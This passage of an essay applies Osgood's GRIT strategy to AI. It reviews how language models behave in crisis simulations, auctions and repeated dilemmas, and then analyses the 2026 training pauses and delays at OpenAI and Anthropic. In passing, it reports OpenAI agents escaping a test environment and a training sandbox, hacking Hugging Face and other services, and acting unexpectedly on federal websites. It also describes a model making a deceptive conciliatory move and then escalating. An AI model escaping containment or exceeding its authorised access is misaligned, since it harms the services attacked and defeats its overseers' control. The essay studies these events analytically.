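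The deadline may not explain all of GPT-5.2's change, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. In one, the side that struck first would probably survive and the other would face annihilation. In another, whoever held more territory on turn 15 would win everything. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's.

The game's rules also help explain why the models left the concessions unused. The state that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a five-point lead won the game outright. If both states backed down equally, neither gained territory. GRIT needs an outcome that both sides prefer to continued escalation, and this game had none because one side's gain was always the other's loss. It was therefore neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt.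 Some prompts also included a warning that backing down would drive away allies. Refusing to concede was mostly good play under these rules, so it is little evidence of how the same models would act in a contest where both sides could gain from restraint.

The games are more informative about how models respond to a restrained rival. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and only hinted that they might use nuclear weapons, although one slowly lost ground. Other models took GPT-5.2's restraint as an opportunity. When GPT-5.2 failed to follow up a nuclear threat, Claude Sonnet 4 concluded that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking".

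In one game, the scenario urged both sides to strike first, but Claude Sonnet 4 opened with something like an initiative, returning its forces to their starting positions. Gemini 3 Flash de-escalated in response. Claude then gradually escalated and won. Osgood's sincerity rule matters in cases like this because a rival deceived by one false initiative will probably ignore the next.

Claude Sonnet 4's signals pose a similar problem. It did what it had signalled in 84% of the moves that scored below 200 for escalation, but went further than it had signalled in 70% of those that scored between 200 and 500. A rival could have watched it keep many small promises and learned little about whether it would keep large ones, which is Wheeler's objection to GRIT. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because Payne grouped the moves by how escalatory they turned out to be, and a move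 that far exceeds its signal is likely to land in a higher group.

### Agents coached to lower their bids

Yao and colleagues studied a capacity auction in which both sides could gain from restraint. They ran it with agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the result depended heavily on the prompt.

Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round settled at the equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing its bid alone. Agents told to maximise their total profit over many rounds recognised that the game was repeated, but changed their behaviour very slowly. A much more detailed prompt produced low bids. It explained that both bidders would profit if they cut their bids by the same factor, and told the agent to signal its intent with a bid well below the equilibrium, match low bids, and punish exploitation with a high bid.

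These instructions amount to tit-for-tat with an opening concession. The experiment therefore shows that agents can carry out such a strategy, but it doesn't show whether they would think of it themselves. The prompt also left out most of what distinguishes GRIT. The agents could not announce a bid in advance, and they were not told to start small or to persist if the rival ignored them.

In one run, two agents that each valued the whole capacity at 2 began by bidding 0.5. One then dropped to 0.1 and the other to 0.2. The lower bidder's profit still rose from 0.50 to about 0.57, so it stayed at 0.1. It reasoned that its rival would also drop to 0.1, since each would then earn 0.90. But the rival was already earning 1.13, so it had reason to follow only if it expected retaliation. The agents nevertheless reached roughly the best joint outcome over three successive trials of ten rounds each.

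A second game produced a sequence closer to GRIT. Two firms each choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Both began at 5 units and earned 25. One cut its output to 4, which reduced its own profit to 24 and raised its rival's to 30. It cut again, to 3.75, before seeing any response. The rival reduced its output to 4 after seeing the first cut, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75 and earning about 28. Their customers would have paid higher prices as a result. Yao and colleagues do not say which prompt they used here, but agents without coaching usually changed their behavior slowly, so these had probably received the cooperative instructions.

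The researchers then made the rival break the pattern by producing 5.625. The agent raised its output to 5 and returned to 3.75 after the rival made amends by cutting to 2.5. In a separate test of how the game ends, the agent began to show less restraint in the ninth round, and in the tenth and last it chose whatever earned it the most.

### Agents that keep backing a failing plan

A delegate that never makes a first concession might still limit the damage by stopping in time. In the dollar auction, for example, a bidder does badly if it keeps raising because of what it has already bid, a tendency psychologists call *escalation of commitment*. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) looked for this tendency in OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from April 2025, across 6,500 trials of an investment task.

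When o4-mini acted alone, it cut its losses. It first chose one of two company divisions to fund, and later had $20 million more to divide between them. It gave its original choice an average of $14.4 million if that division had done well and $4.7 million if it had done badly. When the prompt said that someone else had made the first investment, the failing division got slightly more, $5.2 million. But people in the original version of this experiment put the most money into failing divisions they had chosen themselves.

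This behaviour changed when a different prompt cast o4-mini as an executive who had championed a declining division for two decades, held stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce, and had a child's tuition to pay. The model then gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. The stock options would give a real executive a selfish reason to do this, so the allocation may not have been entirely a mistake. Still, a principal would be wise not to tell its bidding agent that its reputation depends on beating a particular rival.

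Barkett and colleagues also had two copies of the model discuss the decision. The pair backed the failing division in 99.2% of trials when they decided as equals, and in 46.2% when one had the final say. If this is right, adding a second agent to check the first could make escalation worse. But the reported figures are inconsistent. The average share for one of the divisions is given as 46.2% in one group, 99.2% in the other and 48.7% overall, which is impossible for two groups of almost equal size. The task also had no rival, so it didn't test how o4-mini would behave in a bidding war.

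### Models that answer cooperation but rarely offer it

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest comparison of models in repeated dilemmas. It covers 25 models from seven developers, the newest from early 2026. The prompts gave the payoffs, the full history and the number of rounds, usually ten, and labelled the options with arbitrary letters. Affonso measured how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated in the previous round, and how often it did so after its partner had defected.

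| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |

On these figures, Claude Opus 4.6 would respond well to an initiative but would hardly ever make one. Suppose two copies of it, A and B, are stuck in mutual defection, and the rates in the table apply in every round. The chance that at least one of them cooperates in a given round is about 9%. If only A does, B will probably cooperate in the next round. But because B has just defected, A will almost certainly defect in that round, so the chance that both cooperate is only 4%. If A instead followed Osgood's advice and cooperated a second time, the chance would be 93%.

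The calculation may be too optimistic, because the 92.8% is an average over every round that followed a partner's cooperation, and many of those rounds probably came from games in which both players were already cooperating. An initiator needs to know how the model responds to the first cooperative move after a long run of defections. Claude Opus 4.6 and the other most advanced models also played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with one game for each combination.

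The models also behaved differently in the tenth and last round, when nobody could punish them any more. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro never did, although it had cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round. An initiator facing Gemini 3 Pro should therefore avoid an announced end, especially if its largest concession would come last.

These results cannot safely be extended to later models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 57%, while among OpenAI's smallest models the rate fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. A firm that upgrades the model acting on its behalf could find the new version responds to rivals quite differently. By the end of 2026, the developers had also released stronger models than any in these experiments.

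### Reciprocating or repeating oneself

A model can appear to reciprocate without responding to its partner. If one pair of agents always cooperates and another pair always defects, the combined results will show agents cooperating every time their partner has just cooperated and never when it has just defected, even though each agent is only repeating its own move.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, separated the two effects. They ran 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in which each of five models played a copy of itself. Three of the models were small and cheap (GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5), and the other two were Grok 4.20 and Qwen3 235B.

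Suppose, for illustration, that an agent cooperates at these rates:

| Its own last move | Partner cooperated | Partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 90% | 60% |
| Defected | 30% | 10% |

This agent responds to its partner, but its own habit has a stronger effect. The agent's own last move makes a difference of 55 percentage points (row averages of 75% and 20%), while its partner's last move makes a difference of 25 points (column averages of 60% and 35%).

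Han and colleagues found the same ordering in all five models. The gap was modest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and much larger for the others, and Qwen3 cooperated less after its partner cooperated. Some of this persistence may come from the prompts. Each agent had a one-line description in its prompt saying it was either cooperative or selfish, which gave it a reason to keep doing the same thing.

This does not contradict the results for Claude Opus 4.6. That model cannot have been just repeating its own moves, because it cooperated in nearly every first round and habit alone would have kept it cooperating after its partner defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model in both studies, and its habit outweighed its response to its partner by the smallest margin.

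Habit would make an agent that has been escalating slow to answer a concession, so the initiator of GRIT would need to persist for longer than the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest. Once the agent began to cooperate, habit would also make it slower to stop.

Han and colleagues had set out to test whether behaviour changes when every payoff is multiplied by the same number, which shouldn't matter because the incentives stay the same. But Grok 4.20's cooperation rate varied from 27% to 91% across ten scales. Qwen3 and Grok 4.20 also cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative, at both small and large payoffs. A principal that wants a conciliatory delegate therefore has to test how the delegate behaves with realistic payoffs, because telling it to cooperate may have the opposite effect.

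### Repetition compared with formal agreements

Tewolde and colleagues measured how much different arrangements help. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. They prompted each model to maximise its own points. The scores below are averages across four social dilemmas, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

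| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| One round, no support | 0.07 |
| New partner each round, with a detailed record of past behaviour | 0.23 |
| New partner each round, with a simple record | 0.32 |
| Same partner, repeated rounds | 0.59 |
| Neutral mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract with payments | 0.80 |

Repetition is the arrangement closest to the situation Osgood had in mind because, unlike contracts and mediators, it doesn't require both sides to agree to something first. It achieved more than half of the possible gain. Its score rose to 0.99 in a simulation where users gradually switched to the models that earned the most, because models that cooperated with each other displaced the ones that didn't.

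Surprisingly, models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last game than with a newcomer that had no record. If this holds more widely, an initiator that shows restraint towards one rival cannot count on its reputation to get better treatment from others.

### Why the results differ

Gemini 3 Flash was tested in three of these studies. It never made a concession in Payne's crises, but it cooperated 57% of the time in Affonso's dilemmas. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, it almost always defected in single rounds but scored about 0.64 when it played the same partner repeatedly. Most of these differences must come from the situations it was placed in.

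| Study | Could both sides gain from restraint? | Smallest concession | Did the players know when it would end? | What the prompt encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | No | A symbolic gesture | Yes | Not looking weak |
| Yao and colleagues, low bids | Yes | Any cut in a bid | Yes | Signalling, matching and punishing |
| Affonso, prisoner's dilemmas | Yes | One round of cooperation | Yes | No particular strategy |
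| Han and colleagues | Yes | One round of cooperation | Yes | Being cooperative or selfish |
| Tewolde and colleagues, repetition | Yes | Usually one round of cooperation | No, an 80% chance of another round | Maximising one's own points |

Payne's results probably look so different mainly because of the payoffs, since conceding in those crises could only lose ground. The prompt clearly also matters, because Yao and colleagues got selfish bids or low bids from the same model by changing its instructions. Knowing when the game would end weakened restraint in three of the studies, though not equally for every model. These comparisons are rough because the studies also differ in their stories, partners and game lengths.

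None of these studies tests GRIT. Payne's models could make graduated concessions and public statements, but had no shared gain. The coached bidders had a shared gain and could choose the size of their concessions, but could not announce them. In Han and colleagues' dilemmas, and in the prisoner's dilemmas among Affonso's 38 games, agents could only cooperate or defect and could not send messages. No agent was told to announce a small step, carry it out, and persist if the other side refused.

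### An experiment that would test GRIT

A direct test needs a game in which concessions can vary in size and both sides can gain. Suppose two players start every round with 20 points and each choose an escalation level from 0 to 10. Each level of escalation earns a player 1 point and takes 2 from its rival. Each player ends the round with 13 points if both choose 7, and with 20 if both choose 0.

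The experimenters would fix both players at 7 for the first ten rounds, so the test begins with a rivalry already under way. After that, each round would have a 95% chance of being followed by another. A player that drops from 7 to 6 loses 1 point and gives its rival 2. If the rival also drops to 6, both end up 1 point better off. Staying at 7 would count as ignoring the concession, and going above 7 as exploiting it.

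In the first stage, a script would play the initiator and a language model the rival. The script would use or leave out each of three parts of GRIT, which gives eight versions:

| Part of GRIT | Script with it | Script without it |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Announces each step one round ahead and invites a response | Sends no messages |
| Gradual growth | Starts with a step of one level and takes larger ones only after a response | Drops four levels at once |
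| Persistence | Keeps its first step in place and tries twice more if the rival ignores it | Returns to 7 after one refusal |

All eight scripts would respond to exploitation by matching the rival's increase for one round. This design would show which part of GRIT is responsible for its effect, which Lindskold and Collins's experiment with people could not. Two more scripts would serve as comparisons. One would play tit-for-tat, and the other would stay at 7 throughout to show how often the rival reduces its level when there is no concession to respond to.

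The rival's prompt should explain the payoffs and give no advice about strategy. Because models react to irrelevant details, the experimenters should also vary the wording and multiply the payoffs by different amounts. Half the rivals could be told to maximise their own score, and half to beat the initiator by as much as possible. A rival with the second goal has no reason to reciprocate, since each level it gives up reduces its lead by 3 points. Against such a rival, a good version of GRIT would lose little before it stopped.

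A test would need about 390 games per script to have a good chance of detecting a rise in reciprocation from 40% to 50%. Ten scripts would need 3,900 games for each model and goal, fewer than half as many as Han and colleagues ran in total. The main measure should be the initiator's own score, because counting only the rival's cooperation would hide exploitation. Betz found that human players exploited GRIT more often than they exploited tit-for-tat.

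The model would then switch to the role of initiator. The experimenters would give it Osgood's rules and a limit on how many points it could put at risk, then pair it with scripted rivals. One rival would ignore the first two steps and answer the third. Another would exploit every step. A third would reciprocate until the model made its largest concession, then jump to 10. The experimenters could check whether the model made truthful announcements, stayed within its limit and persisted for as long as instructed. Affonso's figures suggest that the model would most likely fail by giving up after one refusal, and the test would show whether instructions can correct that.

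A last stage would let two models play each other freely, once under the ordinary rules and once with a rule that any player 30 points ahead wins. If both players were escalating at 7 and one dropped to 6 while its rival stayed at 7, the player that dropped would fall 3 points further behind each round. Under the 30-point rule, it would have only ten rounds to get a response or change course.

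## Restraint between AI companies and between states

Between July and the end of November 2026, OpenAI halted some of its training twice, Anthropic postponed training its next models, and the heads of both companies called for the industry to slow down. This looks like the beginning of a GRIT exchange, but both companies may instead have slowed down because the same events alarmed them.

### From the employees' statement to 30 November

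In June, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should act. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, should set the rules.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They gave up nothing by signing, so the statement was not an initiative in Osgood's sense. It may still have been useful if the race is a stag hunt. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helped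 establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate.

That month OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

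*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The heads of other companies supported slowing down, but only if others did too.

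OpenAI halted training twice, so accounts of the OpenAI pause give different dates. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the first halt to July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The public learned of it in August, first from Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) and then from OpenAI's own post. The second halt came around 25 September, hours after OpenAI said it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI later gave another reason for the second halt, saying that an agent had escaped from a training sandbox, which is meant to be sealed off. The website incidents and the escape may both have contributed.

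Two announcements followed on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic delayed *pre-training* its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic would use the time to protect the models' weights and improve their alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and was moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work. After training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones.

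Later the same day, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and loosen them only as safeguards improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

### Initiatives, reactions and endorsements

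The steps of 2026 followed Osgood's rules on announcements and invitations unevenly.

| Step | Announced in advance? | What the company gave up | Whom it invited to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | No | Two weeks of some training, and longer for its largest run | Nobody in particular |
| Anthropic's evaluators | Yes | Some secrecy, but little speed | Governments, which it asked to require the same of rivals |
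| OpenAI's second pause | No | Training and testing of its most capable models | Nobody in particular |
| Anthropic's training delay | Mostly | At least six weeks | Congress |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Yes | Two weeks' research use of each new frontier model | Congress |

OpenAI would probably have paused in August whatever its rivals did. In its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, it had committed to pausing development once a model reached "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and it had determined that an unreleased model called Astra had reached that level. It may also have wanted to keep its staff. Several senior safety staff had already left, and in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom argues that more researchers would have followed without a pause.

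Anthropic did not reciprocate at the time. Four days before OpenAI's post, it had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its report. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but a company that considers a pause unnecessary is unlikely to reciprocate one.

The incidents at OpenAI explain its September pause better than Amodei's essay does, although the essay came out about two weeks before the pause. The essay was itself partly a response to an incident. Amodei said he had changed his mind about the pace of AI because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He wanted every company to act as if the attack had happened to it. Anthropic was therefore reacting to OpenAI's accident at least as much as to OpenAI's restraint, much as the Cuban missile crisis moved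 both superpowers towards a test ban.

Anthropic's November delay is a better candidate for a deliberate initiative. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports Amodei's statement that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. But the delay came only weeks after Anthropic said it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, so the company had an internal reason to slow down. Amodei called Anthropic's steps a demonstration of belief in the rules he wanted Congress to pass, and did not present the delay as a response to OpenAI's pauses.

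OpenAI's proposal a few hours later was not reciprocation, because its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the central idea the week before and the proposal contained no new restraint by OpenAI itself. Anthropic also let in evaluators, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) points out that a White House accord has since advocated similar steps across the industry. This is an endorsement, whereas reciprocation would require a rival to let evaluators in because Anthropic had.

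Future steps may be easier to interpret. If OpenAI postponed a training run after another security breach, nobody could tell whether Anthropic's example had influenced the decision. But if OpenAI adopted a 14-day wait for its own new models, the measure would be specific enough to make coincidence unlikely. An initiator that wants to recognise a rival's response should therefore choose a step with a distinctive detail that the rival can copy.

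### How much Anthropic gave up

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates a much smaller effect. A model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where he works, suggests that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

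The two figures measure different things. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If it releases a model six weeks late, it gives up half of its lead with customers. But its researchers keep working during those six weeks and can start the postponed training run with better methods than they would have had in November, so the delay hardly slows the race to automate AI research.

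Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait. He estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

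The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the offer hopelessly small. Amodei's September essay had reminded him of a driver slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He assumes for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models will reach the critical level of capability after six more generations. Six 14-day waits would then add only 12 weeks, even if all research stopped during each one.

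Osgood recommended a small first step, so the size of this one is no objection by itself, though it limits what a rival can learn from the step. Investors didn't seem to think that Anthropic had given up much. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have liked the prospect of rules that would bind Anthropic's rivals too. But a company with no interest in safety would also welcome an 8% rise, so the delay is less convincing than it would have been if the shares had fallen.

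The timing raises a similar doubt. Anthropic had completed the largest initial public offering on record 11 days before, raising $81 billion, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company with that much new money can absorb a six-week delay more easily than most. This supports GRIT's first premise, that the initiator can survive being exploited, but weakens its second, that the rival will believe the restraint is sincere.

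OpenAI's sacrifice is also hard to measure. Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is at most about 0.2% of OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion. The new monitoring is a heavier and more lasting burden, since OpenAI expects it to add an average of 20% to the computing needed for the affected parts of training. None of these figures includes customers lost to a faster rival, the loss that matters most in a race and is hardest for outsiders to estimate.

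### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Companies had promised restraint before 2026, in documents usually called safety frameworks. Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause and replaced it with a framework under which it is to delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a lead.

The second condition makes the promise much weaker in a close race. A company two months ahead would have to delay by at most two months, and a company that thought it was level with its rivals would not have to delay at all. Yet companies feel the most pressure to cut safety work when the race is close. The company also has to judge its own lead, which is hard because rivals keep their best models private. Two companies could each honestly believe the other was ahead, so neither would slow down.

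Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework.

This clause resembles the half of tit-for-tat that responds to defection. It sets out what OpenAI may do when a rival becomes less careful, but doesn't commit OpenAI to anything when a rival becomes more careful. The clause would be closer to GRIT if the requirement to publish a reason applied in both directions. For example, a company could promise to wait 14 days before using a new model in research, regardless of what its rivals did. It would extend the wait to 30 days if one major rival also waited 14, and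 to 60 if all of them did. Rivals would then know in advance how the company would respond to their restraint.

Amodei's November proposals partly resemble graduated reciprocal restraint. Anthropic waits 14 days on its own but wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of everyone, so it is apparently willing to wait at least four times as long if its rivals have to as well. But the longer wait depends on Congress. If OpenAI adopted the 14-day wait voluntarily, the proposals would not commit Anthropic to extend its own.

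### What outsiders can check

A rival can see when a company releases a model, but can't see a delay. Anthropic said it had moved pre-training from November to January, and outsiders have only its word that the run would otherwise have begun in November. OpenAI's first pause raised the same problem. Some people online suspected a marketing exercise, according to 刘 (2026), *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Others wondered whether AI companies would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders can't easily tell a safety pause from a failed run.

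Monitoring a data centre's power supply might not reveal a pause in training a frontier model. Training takes enormous amounts of electricity, which makes computing use seem easier to measure, but a company can use the same chips for other work. During its first pause, OpenAI carried on with smaller training runs, other research and products for customers, and could have used the computers it had set aside for any of these. To confirm a pause, an observer would need records of which jobs ran on the chips.

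Embedded evaluators could read those records. Amodei describes them as the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. An evaluator with an employee's access could compare a training run's original schedule with its actual start date and ask the engineers why it was late. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. By offering them before other concessions, it gave up little speed and made the later concessions easier to believe, which is a sensible order for an initiator that expects suspicion.

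Even so, evaluators at Anthropic can't show Anthropic what OpenAI is doing. Each company would have to admit its own, and let them publish enough for its rivals to rely on. They would also struggle with some commitments more than others:

| Commitment | What an evaluator could examine | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a training run | Schedules and computing records | The company may have planned the delay for other reasons |
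| Wait 14 days before using a model in research | Logs of who used the model and for what | Ordinary coding may also improve the next model |
| Withhold a model from release | The list of customers with access | The company can still use the model itself |
| Limit computing used for research | Records of all jobs on the company's chips | The company may relabel research as customer service |

Another weakness of the 14-day wait is that Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier. If it trained five models, each slightly better than the last, and judged that only the fifth was a real advance, it would wait once, although a stricter observer might have expected five waits. The evaluators would therefore need a definition of a frontier advance as well as access.

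OpenAI has proposed *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure of capability. If a model gives the correct next word an average probability (geometric mean) of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model might score 6. Two companies could test their models on the same unpublished text, with an evaluator watching, and compare results without revealing how they trained the models.

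But a limit on perplexity would still allow a lot of progress. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, and reinforcement learning is what OpenAI had to pause in August. Companies might keep to the limit and compete harder on reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't cover. A company could also deliberately make a model predict the test text badly. OpenAI seems to recognise part of the problem, since it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

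### Why companies cannot simply agree

A direct agreement between the companies would avoid the guesswork about who is responding to whom. Amodei acknowledges, however, that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and European competition law is similar. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to release no new models before March, their customers would get new products later than they would have under competition.

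A good motive is not a reliable defence under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. Companies that agreed to slow down for safety could expect opponents to cite this case against them. They would be freer to share information about dangerous behaviour in their models, because doing so does not fix anyone's output or launch dates.

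GRIT seems to avoid the problem, since a company that slows down alone has made no agreement with its competitors. But inviting them to reciprocate could still cause legal trouble. In 2004 Valassis, an American publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, was in a price war with its only major competitor. On a public call with investors, it announced that it would raise its prices, watch for signs that the competitor was doing the same, and resume the price war if it saw none. This offer had most of the features that Osgood recommended. The Federal Trade Commission charged Valassis with inviting collusion, and the company settled in 2006.

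Regulators might well treat an invitation to test AI models for longer more leniently than an invitation to raise advertising prices. A cautious lawyer would still advise against naming a rival and stating what it should do in return. American law gives much more protection to companies that ask the government for a rule, which may help explain why Amodei addressed his invitation to Congress. But addressing Congress also makes the invitation much weaker, because Congress is not in the race and can take years to respond. A narrow legal exemption for safety agreements, with a regulator present at the talks, would let companies address each other.

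### The dispute over going first

Amodei wants to slow AI down, but he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. His hope that rivals will follow Anthropic rests mainly on what he calls a "race to the top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice.

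This mechanism is more specific than the public opinion Osgood relied on, and Freedman's view of OpenAI's August pause gives it some support. It probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice relative to the talent they attract. A rival may be willing to publish more safety research to recruit ten good engineers, but it would be less willing to postpone its most important product by three months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic has to stay near the front to raise other companies' standards, but that this also draws them into a faster race. Amodei admits this tension.

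His plan may also be too weak for its purpose. In September he argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock estimate that even the 60-day wait he wants written into law would delay superintelligence by only about four months.

Lifland argues for a much larger first step. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks a domestic slowdown cannot make the risks very small, because doing so would take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter.

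The model by Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND helps show when this could work. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, China holds back only if it rates the shared danger above 2. A full American pause would make acceleration more tempting to China. If the pause cut the American chance of reaching AGI first from one in four to one in ten, China would get 9.2 minus the danger by accelerating, compared with 6 if both countries kept to the baseline pace. It would then hold back only if it rated the danger above 3.2.

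On these numbers, China is more likely to reciprocate the milder step, but that step may do less to change its mind about the danger. A government that sees its rival give up a valuable lead has reason to ask what frightened its rival. If an American pause raised China's estimate of the danger from 1 to 4, the game would change from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. A six-week delay by one company probably could not raise the estimate that much. Lifland's plan depends on the pause alarming China enough to outweigh the opportunity it creates, and on China reciprocating before the American lead runs out. Reaching an agreement can take years, and the talks that led to the 1963 test ban began in 1958.

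Sceptics doubt that anyone will go first on this scale. Even *Pacing the Frontier*, which many leading researchers signed, describes intense competitive pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. The events of 2026 suggest that some companies will take small steps unilaterally, but none will take large ones. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave up weeks of time, but neither stopped. The day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

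The usual objection is that any American slowdown would give China the lead. Amodei replies, and Mowshowitz agrees, that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, such as controls on exports of AI chips. This reply is reasonable for a delay of weeks or a few months. For a longer delay, whether it is reasonable depends on how large the lead is and whether it would shrink steadily or collapse during the slowdown.

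Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, questions whether racing is in the racer's interest. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, she argued that the idea of an arms race fits AI poorly because the winner may be the AI itself. In the RAND model, a country whose rival has already accelerated always does better by accelerating too. With the same numbers, accelerating raises its payoff from 4 to 6, before subtracting the danger. The danger is the same either way because the first country to accelerate has already caused all of it.

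Grace's argument suggests that this last assumption may be wrong. Suppose one reckless country creates a danger of 3, and two create a danger of 6. The second country now gets 1 by holding back and 0 by joining in, so it should hold back even if its rival keeps racing. This result depends on how much danger a second racer adds. If the first careless developer would probably cause the catastrophe anyway, joining adds little danger and the RAND result holds. If each careless developer is a separate chance of disaster, or if competition makes the leader more careless, Grace's conclusion becomes much more plausible. Nearly every country in a race will also believe that its own developers are the safer ones.

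### The United States and China

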